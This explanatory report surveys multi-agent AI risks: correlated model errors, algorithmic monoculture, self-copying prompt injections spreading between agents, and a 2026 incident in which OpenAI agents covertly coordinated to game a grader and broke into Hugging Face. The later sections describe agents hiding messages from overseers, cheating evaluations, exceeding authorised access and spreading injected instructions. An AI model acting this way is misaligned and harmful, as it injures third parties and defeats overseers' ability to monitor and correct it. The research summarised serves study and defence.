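The diners and the song agents gained nothing by agreeing, whereas agents in the naming game described earlier earn points for it. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that populations of 24 agents choosing from ten names settled on a single name within about 15 rounds with three of the four models tested. Populations of 200 reached agreement about as quickly. The prompts never mentioned a population, so the agents were only trying to match one partner at a time. In one test with two names, agents that matched on their first try repeated the name 99.4% of the time, and those that failed switched 97.3% of the time.

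The shared bias towards one name came from how agents chose after two failures. After one particular sequence of failures, they chose the name M 85% of the time. After the same sequence with the names exchanged, they chose the other name, Q, only 45% of the time. A model with no preference would have produced equal rates. M therefore tended to win more often, so agents remembered more successes with M.

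Conventions of this kind are harder to break than informational cascades. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when people benefit from doing the same thing, each new member strengthens the pattern. In the naming game, a minority promoting a rival name produces only a mixed state unless it is large enough to convert everyone. The size needed depends on the model and is larger when the population would have favoured the established name anyway. In similar experiments with people, the minority had to be about 25% of the group.

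The size of a population affects which convention it adopts. Flint and colleagues measured how likely four models were to choose each word after every possible recent history, then used those probabilities to simulate populations too large to run with real model calls. Across 11 pairs of words, interaction could strengthen a preference that a model already had, as well as create or reverse preferences as described earlier. For "her" and "his", the four models started with nearly identical preferences, but two settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

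In small groups, either word could win through early luck. As groups grew, the favoured word won more often, until it won every time the group agreed. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100%. The group size at which luck stopped mattering ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Larger populations made conventions more predictable, but the song experiment gives no reason to expect the same of herding. The difference is probably due to how many agents see the early choices. In the naming game, agents meet in random pairs and remember only their last few meetings, so an early coincidence reaches a small part of a large population. In the song worlds, every agent saw a running total that included the first recommendations, so the first 30 agents could influence all 690 that followed.

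## Many agents on one model: correlated errors and shared outages

The song agents converged because each could see what the others had chosen. In common-mode failure, agents fail together because they share a component, even if they can't see each other's choices. In a shared outage, the component stops working, and everyone who depends on it soon notices. In a shared error of judgement, the component works normally but leads its users to the same mistake, and each user sees only a plausible answer. A second supplier protects against an outage, but not against an error that its own product also makes.

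### A faulty update on 8.5 million machines

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to Windows computers running Falcon, its software for detecting attacks, with new patterns for Falcon to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the new patterns used 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read past the end of a list in memory and crashed Windows.

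The mismatch had existed since February. Earlier updates and the company's tests accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never had to read it. A separate checking program expected 21 items and approved the update.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Computers that were offline during that time were not affected. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. The disruption was much larger than that share suggests because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Withdrawing the update did not repair machines that had already crashed, and the number online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July.

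The damage depended only on how many machines ran the software and received the update, because crashes did not spread from one computer to another. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages. If the first stage had covered 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, provided staff noticed before starting the next stage. An AI company that replaces the model behind millions of agents can likewise update them all at once or update a few first.

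### Why a thousand agents can be little better than ten

Shared errors of judgement are harder to see, but we can calculate how much they matter. Suppose N agents estimate the same quantity. Each agent's error has variance σ² (its average squared size, if errors average zero), and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors consists of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

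[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Averaging over more agents shrinks the independent part of their error but leaves the shared part unchanged. Suppose surveyors value a house with a typical error of £10,000 each. If their errors are independent, the typical error of the average is about £3,160 for ten surveyors and £316 for a thousand. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, it is about £6,080 for ten and £5,480 for a thousand, so the extra 990 surveyors reduce it by only £600.

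Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the effective number of independent agents:

| Correlation between errors | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | unlimited |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The limit is 1/ρ. The formula covers only errors that vary from case to case. If every surveyor learned a method that always overvalues houses by £5,000, averaging their valuations would not remove that error.

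### How alike language models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

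Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of this agreement may come from the questions. Even so, the agreement rate shows that buying from several companies gives less independence than the number of companies suggests, though the rate is not the ρ in the formula.

Later studies support this. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested a second checker from a different model family and found that its errors were no more independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) studied 38 models and concluded that the number of agents, companies or model families is a poor guide to whether agents will fail together. How similarly the models generate their answers is a better one.

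The correlation between two models' scores also depends on the task. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), it ranged from −0.45 on a molecule-design task to +0.50 on a route-planning task. An operator therefore cannot measure ρ for a pair of models on one task and assume it holds on others.

### When a better shared algorithm lowers the total

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is a rare shock that hits them all, as a single disease can destroy a field of identical crops. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even without a shock.

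In their model, two firms each hire one person, going in random order. Each firm either ranks the applicants itself or uses an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Suppose there are three applicants, one of them outstanding and the other two equally ordinary. A manager ranks the outstanding one first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. For the algorithm, the figures are 70%, 15% and 15%.

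| Firm 1 uses | Firm 2 uses | Firm 1 hires the best applicant | Firm 2 hires the best applicant | Either firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Manager | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Algorithm | Manager | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does, yet both do worse when both use it than when neither does. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to the new link in Braess's road network. If the first firm misses the best applicant, the second corrects the mistake 70% of the time when it relies on its own manager, but only half the time when it uses the same ranking as the first.

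The theorem shows only that some algorithms more accurate than the managers have this effect. If the algorithm in this example ranked the best applicant first 80% of the time, sharing it would raise the total to 90%. Kim and colleagues found a similar balance when they simulated hiring with real résumés. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. Firms did best when they used the latest model from each company, although those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

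Applicants can be worse off even when firms are not. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When the firms used randomly assigned language models, about 20% received none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

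### More capable models in a simulated market

Markets add feedback, because correlated decisions change the price that everyone sees next. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They split each model's trades into a response to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a remainder, which included reactions to price trends and analysts' opinions. The remainders were more strongly correlated between more capable models, but whether the models came from the same company made no significant difference. Even a very large mix of such models would keep about half the variance of a single model.

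Three limitations weaken this as evidence of shared mistakes. The remainder can include sensible reactions, so two models will look more alike if both interpret an analyst's view correctly. The 21 pairs come from only seven models. The researchers also averaged each model's five answers per scenario, which hides disagreement between copies of the same model.

They then simulated a market in which copies of one model traded alongside random traders. With accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as the share of language model agents grew. In another version, they falsely told every agent, in eight comments each round, that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language model agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the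 true value fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the false ones.

The comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures whether agents follow instructions. It shows that agreement helps when the shared information is right and hurts when it is wrong. It does not show that greater capability made the damage worse, because the researchers tested only three models in these markets, and the models differed in more than capability.

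### AI-managed savings and synchronised selling

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated AI agents managing many people's investments. The agents follow fixed rules instead of calling language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their opinions on measurements of real models, including measurements by Ross and colleagues. Each agent forms a view of 20 stocks, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades. The underlying price movements come from 8,312 days of real returns on large American companies between 1990 and 2022. In the main version, the agents manage 5% of the market.

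Kohli assumed that one company supplies 80.5% of the agents, its share of chatbot use in September 2026, and that 40% of the variation in agents' views comes from clients' own circumstances. The average correlation between two agents' views is then about 0.49, so by the 1/ρ rule millions of agents count as about two independent investors. Splitting the market among a huge number of equal suppliers would raise that number only to about 3.5, because the views of different suppliers' models would still be correlated.

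In the simulation, having more suppliers did not make a market-wide sell-off milder. When agents' views change, they mostly sell one share to buy another. The whole market falls when agents' safety rules make them sell everything at once. Half the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve them after a loss of 15%. Each rule protects the agent's client, but the resulting sales can push prices down and trigger more sales.

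Kohli measured how far the agents' trading pushed the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. In the main results this was about 1.4% of the market's value, and he tested several ways to reduce it:

| Change | Effect on the worst five-day falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal suppliers instead of one dominant one | no measurable change |
| Much more personalised views | 6% larger |
| Strong random variation added to each agent's views | 12% larger |
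| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A limit on agents' trading once it exceeds 20% of daily volume | 35% smaller |
| Different settings for each agent's safety rules | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

The random variation also cost clients the equivalent of about 2.3% a year, mainly because it multiplied their trading, while the successful combination had no measurable cost. Among single remedies, varying the settings worked best for rules triggered by volatility, and spreading out trades worked best for rules triggered by losses.

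Supplier concentration did matter when false information reached only one supplier's agents. The market fell by about 1.05% when that supplier was dominant, compared with 0.19% when it was one of ten equal suppliers. When the false information reached every supplier's agents, the market fell by about 1.2–1.3% whether or not one supplier dominated.

Kohli also replayed the 2020 market crash with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points. With the combined remedies, they deepened it by about 2.5 points, though this figure is very uncertain. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents made the lowest point slightly less severe because they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

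The finding about suppliers depends on how Kohli built the simulation. Safety rules are separate from the models, and agents from every supplier use the same mix of rules. If each supplier's model determined when its agents sold, using a variety of suppliers might help more. The simulation also leaves out traders who would buy from the agents at a discount or sell ahead of them.

### Identical agents that disagreed

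A European Central Bank working paper found that copies of one model can also differ. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, gave 30 copies of the model DeepSeek R1 the same instructions and set its randomness to zero. Each represented an investor deciding whether to withdraw from a fund with 50 investors, 20 of whom never withdraw. Withdrawing pays 1. If W others withdraw, staying pays

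2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments. The factor of 1.25 reflects the loss from selling assets in a hurry. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody else withdraws, 1.00 when 20 do and 0.79 when 29 do. The right choice therefore depends on what the others will do.

When θ was below 0.5 or above 0.77, one choice was best whatever the others did, and all the agents made it. Between those values, they split. In their written reasoning, some expected everyone to choose the outcome best for the group, so they stayed. Others withdrew because they expected caution or treated the other agents' choices as coin tosses.

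This disagreement prevented a full run on the fund but still did harm, because in the middle range everyone would have done best if all had stayed. It was also not a dependable safeguard. The researchers attribute it to tiny numerical differences between runs, which tipped the model towards one of several defensible arguments. Removing the financial setting from the prompt reduced withdrawals.

The agents then received slightly different private estimates of θ instead of its true value. In a round that the researchers examined closely, this made the agents' reasoning more alike, and all 30 planned to withdraw if their estimate fell below a threshold. Their decisions still varied because their estimates differed, with 14 staying and 16 withdrawing.

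### When different prompts, data and goals are enough

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) distinguishes three ways to make agents differ: randomness in their output, different prompts, and different underlying models. Evidence on prompts is mixed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), changing the prompt raised the effective number of distinct ideas from 3.3 to about 4.0. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that prompt wording had little effect on the variety of research proposals, while mixing three models increased it. Both studies measured the variety of ideas, but agents with varied ideas may still make the same mistakes.

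Whether variety helps depends on where the shared error comes from. Suppose 30% of the variance of each agent's error comes from its model, 20% from information that all agents receive, and 50% from its own circumstances. The errors of two agents with the same model and information then have a correlation of 0.5. Giving the agents separate information lowers the correlation to 0.3, and giving them unrelated models lowers it to 0.2. Eliminating the correlation requires both changes, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that unrelated models are hard to find.

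Separate data can therefore be enough when the model is sound and the danger is everyone reacting to the same signal. Different goals or settings can be enough when the danger is everyone acting at the same moment, as with Kohli's safety rules. But these differences must affect the decision that matters, because a thousand agents with different personalities will still sell together if they share one rule for when to sell.

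Even in a population that runs several models, most of the activity can also come from one of them. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, built markets with five agents from each of three small models. When they added explanatory text to an announcement of layoffs, the share of orders from agents running Mistral rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, although these were still only a third of the agents.

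Agents that share a model all stop working when it goes offline, even if their prompts, data and goals differ. Similarly, CrowdStrike's customers had their computers crash at the same time, whatever their line of business. To keep working through an outage, agents need a second supplier, and limits on supplier concentration could encourage this. The second supplier needs enough spare capacity for every agent that loses the first, because they will all turn to it at once.

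## Instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent

Language model agents can pass text to one another because they write as well as read, whereas the faulty CrowdStrike update did not pass from one computer to another.

A language model receives its owner's request, a colleague's email and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell information from instructions. Someone can exploit this by hiding instructions in text that an agent will read, which security researchers call prompt injection. An ordinary injection affects one agent, but an injection becomes contagious if the agent repeats the instructions in messages or files that other agents read. Many agents keep notes between sessions, so the instructions can outlast the conversation that delivered them. Researchers call an agent infected if it has kept the instructions and is likely to pass them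 on.

### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of others that each infected agent infects:

R = contacts per day × chance of transmission per contact × days infected

Suppose an infected agent writes to ten others a day, each of them has a 5% chance of adopting the text, and its owner cleans it up after four days. Then R is 10 × 0.05 × 4 = 2. Halving any one of the three factors lowers R to 1.

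As with loop gain, the threshold is 1, although growth slows once uninfected agents become scarce. If a share v of the agents is immune, each infected agent infects only R × (1 − v) others, which is below 1 when

v > 1 − 1/R

| | R = 2 | R = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| New infections in the fifth generation, if nobody is immune | 32 | 3,125 |
| Share that must be immune to stop growth | 50% | 80% |
| Infections caused by each infected agent, if 60% are immune | 0.8 | 2 |
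| Result with 60% immune | dies out after about five infections | keeps doubling at first |

The formula assumes that agents meet at random and that a single contact can be enough to pass on an instruction, although some behaviours spread only after several contacts. Immunity may also be unevenly distributed. Agents that share a model tend to be immune or susceptible together, so a population that is 80% immune can include a team with no immune agents.

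### From email assistants to agent platforms

Researchers first demonstrated self-copying instructions in 2024. Morris II spread among email assistants that automatically stored incoming mail and drew on it when writing new messages, as *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) recounts. Prompt Infection spread through direct messages between connected agents. Agent Smith used an image instead of text. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image started in one agent's memory and spread through a simulated population as agents met in pairs. The 2024 demonstrations showed that self-copying was possible, but in simplified settings and with models that are now well out of date.

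*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, March 2026) tested an attack on unmodified copies of OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents with more than 40,000 active installations, on an isolated network. A trial succeeded only if the victim saved the attack text in its settings, carried out the attached instruction after a restart, and passed the text on. This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40% with the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. Some agents refused to carry out the instruction but still passed the text on, so blocking harmful commands would not by itself stop the spread.

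The researchers followed chains of infection for up to five hops, or transmissions from one agent to another. Chains that relied on direct messages averaged 3.0 hops, because agents weakened the text by rewording it. Chains that used add-ons from OpenClaw's marketplace averaged 4.8.

Zhang and colleagues also projected an R of 2.0 to 4.2 by multiplying the success rates by an assumed five contacts per round. Those rates allowed up to three attempts on the same victim. First attempts succeeded 22–62% of the time, which would give an R of 1.1 to 3.1. Both ranges could be too low because they count only one round of contacts. No infected agent removed the text by itself in five restarts, so an infection could last until a person intervened. OpenClaw's optional sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, blocked the attack completely, but none of the public configurations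 the researchers examined had it turned on.

Two months later, Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, showed that a text could also spread between different agent platforms. They used their own test accounts on three platforms, whose names they withheld while the developers worked on repairs. Chains reached three hops, including one that crossed platforms. No one had to act after the first message, because the agents started on a schedule and read their own saved files. Blocking messages on one platform stopped the spread but left the first agent infected, while blocking file changes prevented lasting infection but not transmission. Preventing both required blocking both messages and file changes, which leaves an agent able to do little useful work. The study gives mostly aggregate results, so it shows that such chains are possible but not how often they would succeed.

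### Ideas that spread by persuasion

The earlier attacks mostly disguised the text as routine instructions. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) investigated whether agents would also spread an idea because they had come to believe in it. The paper defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents who adopt it to pass it on, and it used an automated search to find mind viruses that spread well.

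Their first setting was a team of six agents sharing a coding project. One agent began with a belief and could only message the others. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if, at the end, its private notes clearly advocated the belief.

Harmless beliefs spread widely. In one team running on Claude Haiku 4.5, agents adopted whale welfare as a cause, wrote code for translating whale sounds and planned to contact whale researchers, although they had no email access. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 spread the belief that AI systems should dominate people among themselves, but agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. Gemini agents that adopted this belief stopped their assigned work and often discussed converting or shutting out colleagues who had not. Seriously harmful actions were rare. Far fewer agents adopted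 any of the beliefs when the first agent could contact only one colleague, who then had to persuade the rest.

The second setting tested longer chains. An infected agent met a new one, and each had ten turns to talk or act. The researchers then erased the conversation, so the idea could survive only in the new agent's files. If that agent was infected, it went on to meet others.

Some beliefs survived ten hops largely intact, but many changed as agents retold them in their own words. A text about American dominance became one about agents' dependence on the computer systems they run on. The rate of infection did not fall as the original belief faded, so a text can keep spreading after its author's intended message is lost.

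Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested texts with specific instructions, such as creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency or deleting a user's files. All four texts they studied spread among both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents. Agents that had added the text to their standing instructions, which they read every time they start, infected 55% of the agents they met. Agents that had saved it in another file infected only 17%, mostly because they never brought it up. An outbreak grows if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of infection per meeting. That threshold is about two meetings when the text is in the standing instructions and six when it is in another file. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions could therefore make outbreaks much harder to sustain. In chains of 20 hops, a few altered versions spread better than the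 originals, which suggests that such texts could evolve.

Resistance varied by model, but more capable models were not always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely. Even the agent that the researchers had infected deleted the text and warned the agent it met. GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible as the smaller Haiku 4.5. The researchers had developed the texts on Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so other models might be more susceptible to texts developed on them. However, a separate search for texts that would work on Sonnet 4.6 failed.

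Agents spread the texts less when they had a job to do, mainly because infected agents focused on their work and failed to pass the texts on. Agents that believed they were talking on a social network were more suspicious of what they read.

The most effective defence was a short paragraph in the agents' standing instructions that warned them about ideas that promote their own spread. It stopped the texts completely. The researchers then tried more than 150 new texts on warned Haiku 4.5 agents, and none spread beyond one hop. Some warned agents also persuaded infected ones to delete the text, which shortened those infections. If each infected agent meets four others and infects half of them, R is 2, so warning just over half the population would be enough to stop the spread. But the search covered only one model and one method of writing texts, and a more sophisticated attack might get past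 the warning.

### Assistants connected only by shared files

A text can spread between agents that do not exchange messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus*, published in September 2026, simulates assistants that belong to different people and never contact one another. Their owners share reports, code and other files, and ask their assistants to read or write them.

In 36 simulated workplaces and social groups of 3 to 12 people, each starting with one contaminated file, 38% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro were eventually infected. The researchers also simulated groups of 30, with three contaminated files each, where they could count who infected whom. Assistants infected early passed the infection to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and R later fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. By the formula above, 23% to 52% of assistants would have had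 to be immune to prevent growth.

Low exposure limited the spread more than resistance did. An assistant that read a contaminated file adopted its contents 69–100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18–55% of the files that uninfected assistants read were contaminated. About half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Protecting the people and files with the most readers first could therefore limit the spread more than protecting the same number at random. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, so clearing the assistants' memories without removing such files would not end an outbreak.

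The main experiments relied on an outside service run by the attacker, which restored the text whenever an assistant sent it a file. Allowing assistants to contact only approved sites would block that service. The cost of developing the text is another obstacle. The researchers needed 4,002 test runs to produce one that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, and they stopped after 571 runs on Grok 4.6 because of the expense.

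### Programs that break into computers

A self-copying text differs from a computer worm, a program that breaks into one machine after another. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to find each machine's weaknesses and plan its attack. The worm runs the model on machines it has already captured, so no AI company can cut off its access to the model. In 15 trials of a week each on an isolated network of 33 machines, it copied itself to an average of 62% of them.

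The worm can infect machines that do not use AI, and warning agents about suspicious ideas would not protect its victims. They need software updates and networks that isolate machines from one another. A self-copying text, by contrast, spreads by using the permissions an agent already has. An attack can combine the two if a text persuades an agent to install a harmful program.

### Moltbook and the competition for attention

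In most of these experiments, an agent had little to read besides the text. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents launched in late January 2026 and organised like Reddit, offers a more realistic test. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), its homepage listed more than 2.8 million agents and 1.5 million posts. Far fewer agents took part regularly, and Papadopoulos and colleagues put the peak number interacting in the tens of thousands.

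People tried to manipulate agents there. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied nine days of activity by 27,269 agents. It found that prompt injection made up 3.7% of attacks and social engineering, or manipulation through ordinary persuasion, made up 31.9%. Adversarial posts attracted six times as much engagement as normal ones, but engagement doesn't show that an agent was infected, since an agent can reply to a post to reject it.

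Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for evidence that such instructions spread in a collection of 1.4 million Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026. After removing a large spam campaign, they identified about 2,000 posts by some 400 authors that seemed designed to spread themselves. In nearly every group of similar posts, one or a few accounts had written most of them. In the clearest example, seven accounts, probably run by one person, posted at regular intervals an invitation for agents to post in a particular forum and repeat the invitation. Some other agents complied, but they stopped when the seven accounts did, which means the invitation had travelled at most one hop from those accounts.

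A mock religion called Crustafarianism did slightly better. Other agents kept posting about it for a while after its main promoter slowed down, but people had also heard of it and may have told their agents to join in.

The researchers' experiments suggest why spread was so limited. They built a private copy of Moltbook, filled it with posts by other agents, and searched again for contagious texts. Some posts infected one agent, but that agent mixed the idea with everything else it had read when it wrote its own posts, and no text reached a second agent. The only partial success was a post that persuaded agents to install a program, which then rewrote their instructions. At best, it infected about 60% of Gemini 3 Flash agents in a single hop.

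The structure of the real site also makes long chains less likely. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites evidence that agents mostly broadcast and seldom converse. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.6% of upvotes. An infected agent's post will therefore usually go unnoticed, though a rare popular one could reach thousands of agents at once. An attacker also gains little from self-copying instructions, because flooding such a site with automated posts is easier.

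Moltbook is therefore good evidence that crude self-copying texts do not easily take over a public forum. The search for spread began with a list of telltale phrases, so it could have missed subtler texts. Moltbook is also weaker evidence about other places, such as companies, where agents read fewer messages and have more reason to trust them. Some of those agents may be reachable only through other agents, and self-copying would be most useful to an attacker in that case.

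### Contagion without a designer

The texts in these experiments came from people who wanted them to spread, but self-copying can also arise without anyone planning it. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reported that a system OpenAI uses internally to attack its own models had found prompt injections that agents copied into their emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulations and planned to train future models to resist such texts.

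Harmful behaviour may start even without an injection. Wu and colleagues propose that one agent occasionally takes a forbidden shortcut, and others adopt it when it is presented to them as work already under way. To test the second step, they gave agents tasks in which harmful steps had already begun and told them to continue. The agents took harmful actions in 40–95% of these cases, depending on the model, compared with 0–5% of normal tasks. They were also more likely to do harm than when asked to directly. The experiment measured how readily an agent continues a harmful plan. It did not test whether such plans spread through a population unaided, because the researchers inserted the unfinished work themselves.

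## The 1,200 OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI started harmful work themselves, whereas in the experiment that closed the last section they only continued harmful work that researchers had inserted. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task. The agents found an unintended way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). At OpenAI's offices, two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research studied the records of about 1,300 agents.

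### From a request for help to an attack

The dates below come from METR and from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving one another messages |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' messages, but they decide not to stop the test |
| 4–7 July | Agents' traffic knocks out an internal system; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing |
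| 8 July | An agent with an impossible task asks others for help; over 50 are posting within hours |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more join in |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stop running at once, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |
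| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July and reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models or data sets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. It had learned of that role only a week after the attack ended, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called OpenAI's monitoring inadequate.

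The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat on a test. Each task required an agent to retrieve a secret code from a program by exploiting one particular flaw. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the codes without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would inspect their records and reject codes obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this grader worked.

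As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so the others had difficulty learning whether a submission had worked. New agents picked up the mistaken belief from their predecessors' notes.

### How the agents divided the work

One agent with an unusually large computing allowance took over the notes of the agent that first asked for help. It then sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the message board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work traceable to this agent.

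The agents also agreed on rules for when to act. They named owners for shared files and posted HOLD, VETO or STOP to keep one another from interfering. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a backup but hesitated because only the owner was supposed to write the file. It checked how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well when another agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead.

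After one agent accidentally posted in another's name, some agents began signing messages cryptographically. At least 19 had done so by 13 July, but signed messages made up less than 1% of all messages.

### What was emergent

Nobody at OpenAI planned these roles and rules, but the agents' willingness to cooperate came partly from training. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official tool. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during the run.

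The agents' similarity could explain much of what they did. About 95% ran on the same unreleased model, and copies of one model tend to reach the same ideas. Two agents appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart, and others had set up a separate message board before the main one. But similarity alone does not explain the timing of the attack. The share of active agents taking part jumped from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July, after one agent showed the others a method that worked. Its message gave all of these similar agents the same reason to act, and they were ready to respond in the same way.

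Another explanation is ordinary coordination towards an assigned goal. The agents faced the same obstacle, so a way past the grader would have helped them all. METR used AI to classify the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. Getting information about the grader or access to it was a motive for 97 agents, following an assignment or dividing up work for 25, and helping peers or the group for 21.

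This explanation accounts less well for agents that took risks for others. Some, including one that still had a very large computing allowance, agreed to experiments that could ruin their own attempts. However, many of these volunteers believed they had little to lose because they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the calculated code.

In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) argues that the agents formed a tribe instead of a swarm. In a swarm, such as a flock of birds, each member reacts to its neighbours. A tribe has shared norms, members who make sacrifices for it, and institutions that preserve its knowledge. On this reading, belonging to the group changed what individual agents would do.

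The best evidence for this comes from an agent that considered emailing a real researcher to ask for access to private data. It asked the other agents for consent, and dropped the idea when one objected that this would be social engineering. Group influence also worked in the other direction. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The signing scheme outlasted the agents that invented it, because a later set of agents found the message board and adopted the scheme.

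METR's evidence suggests that the agents tried to alter their records to fool an automated grader, and METR found no case in which they changed past entries. Morris also treats these attempts as a community shaping its own history, a broader purpose than the evidence suggests.

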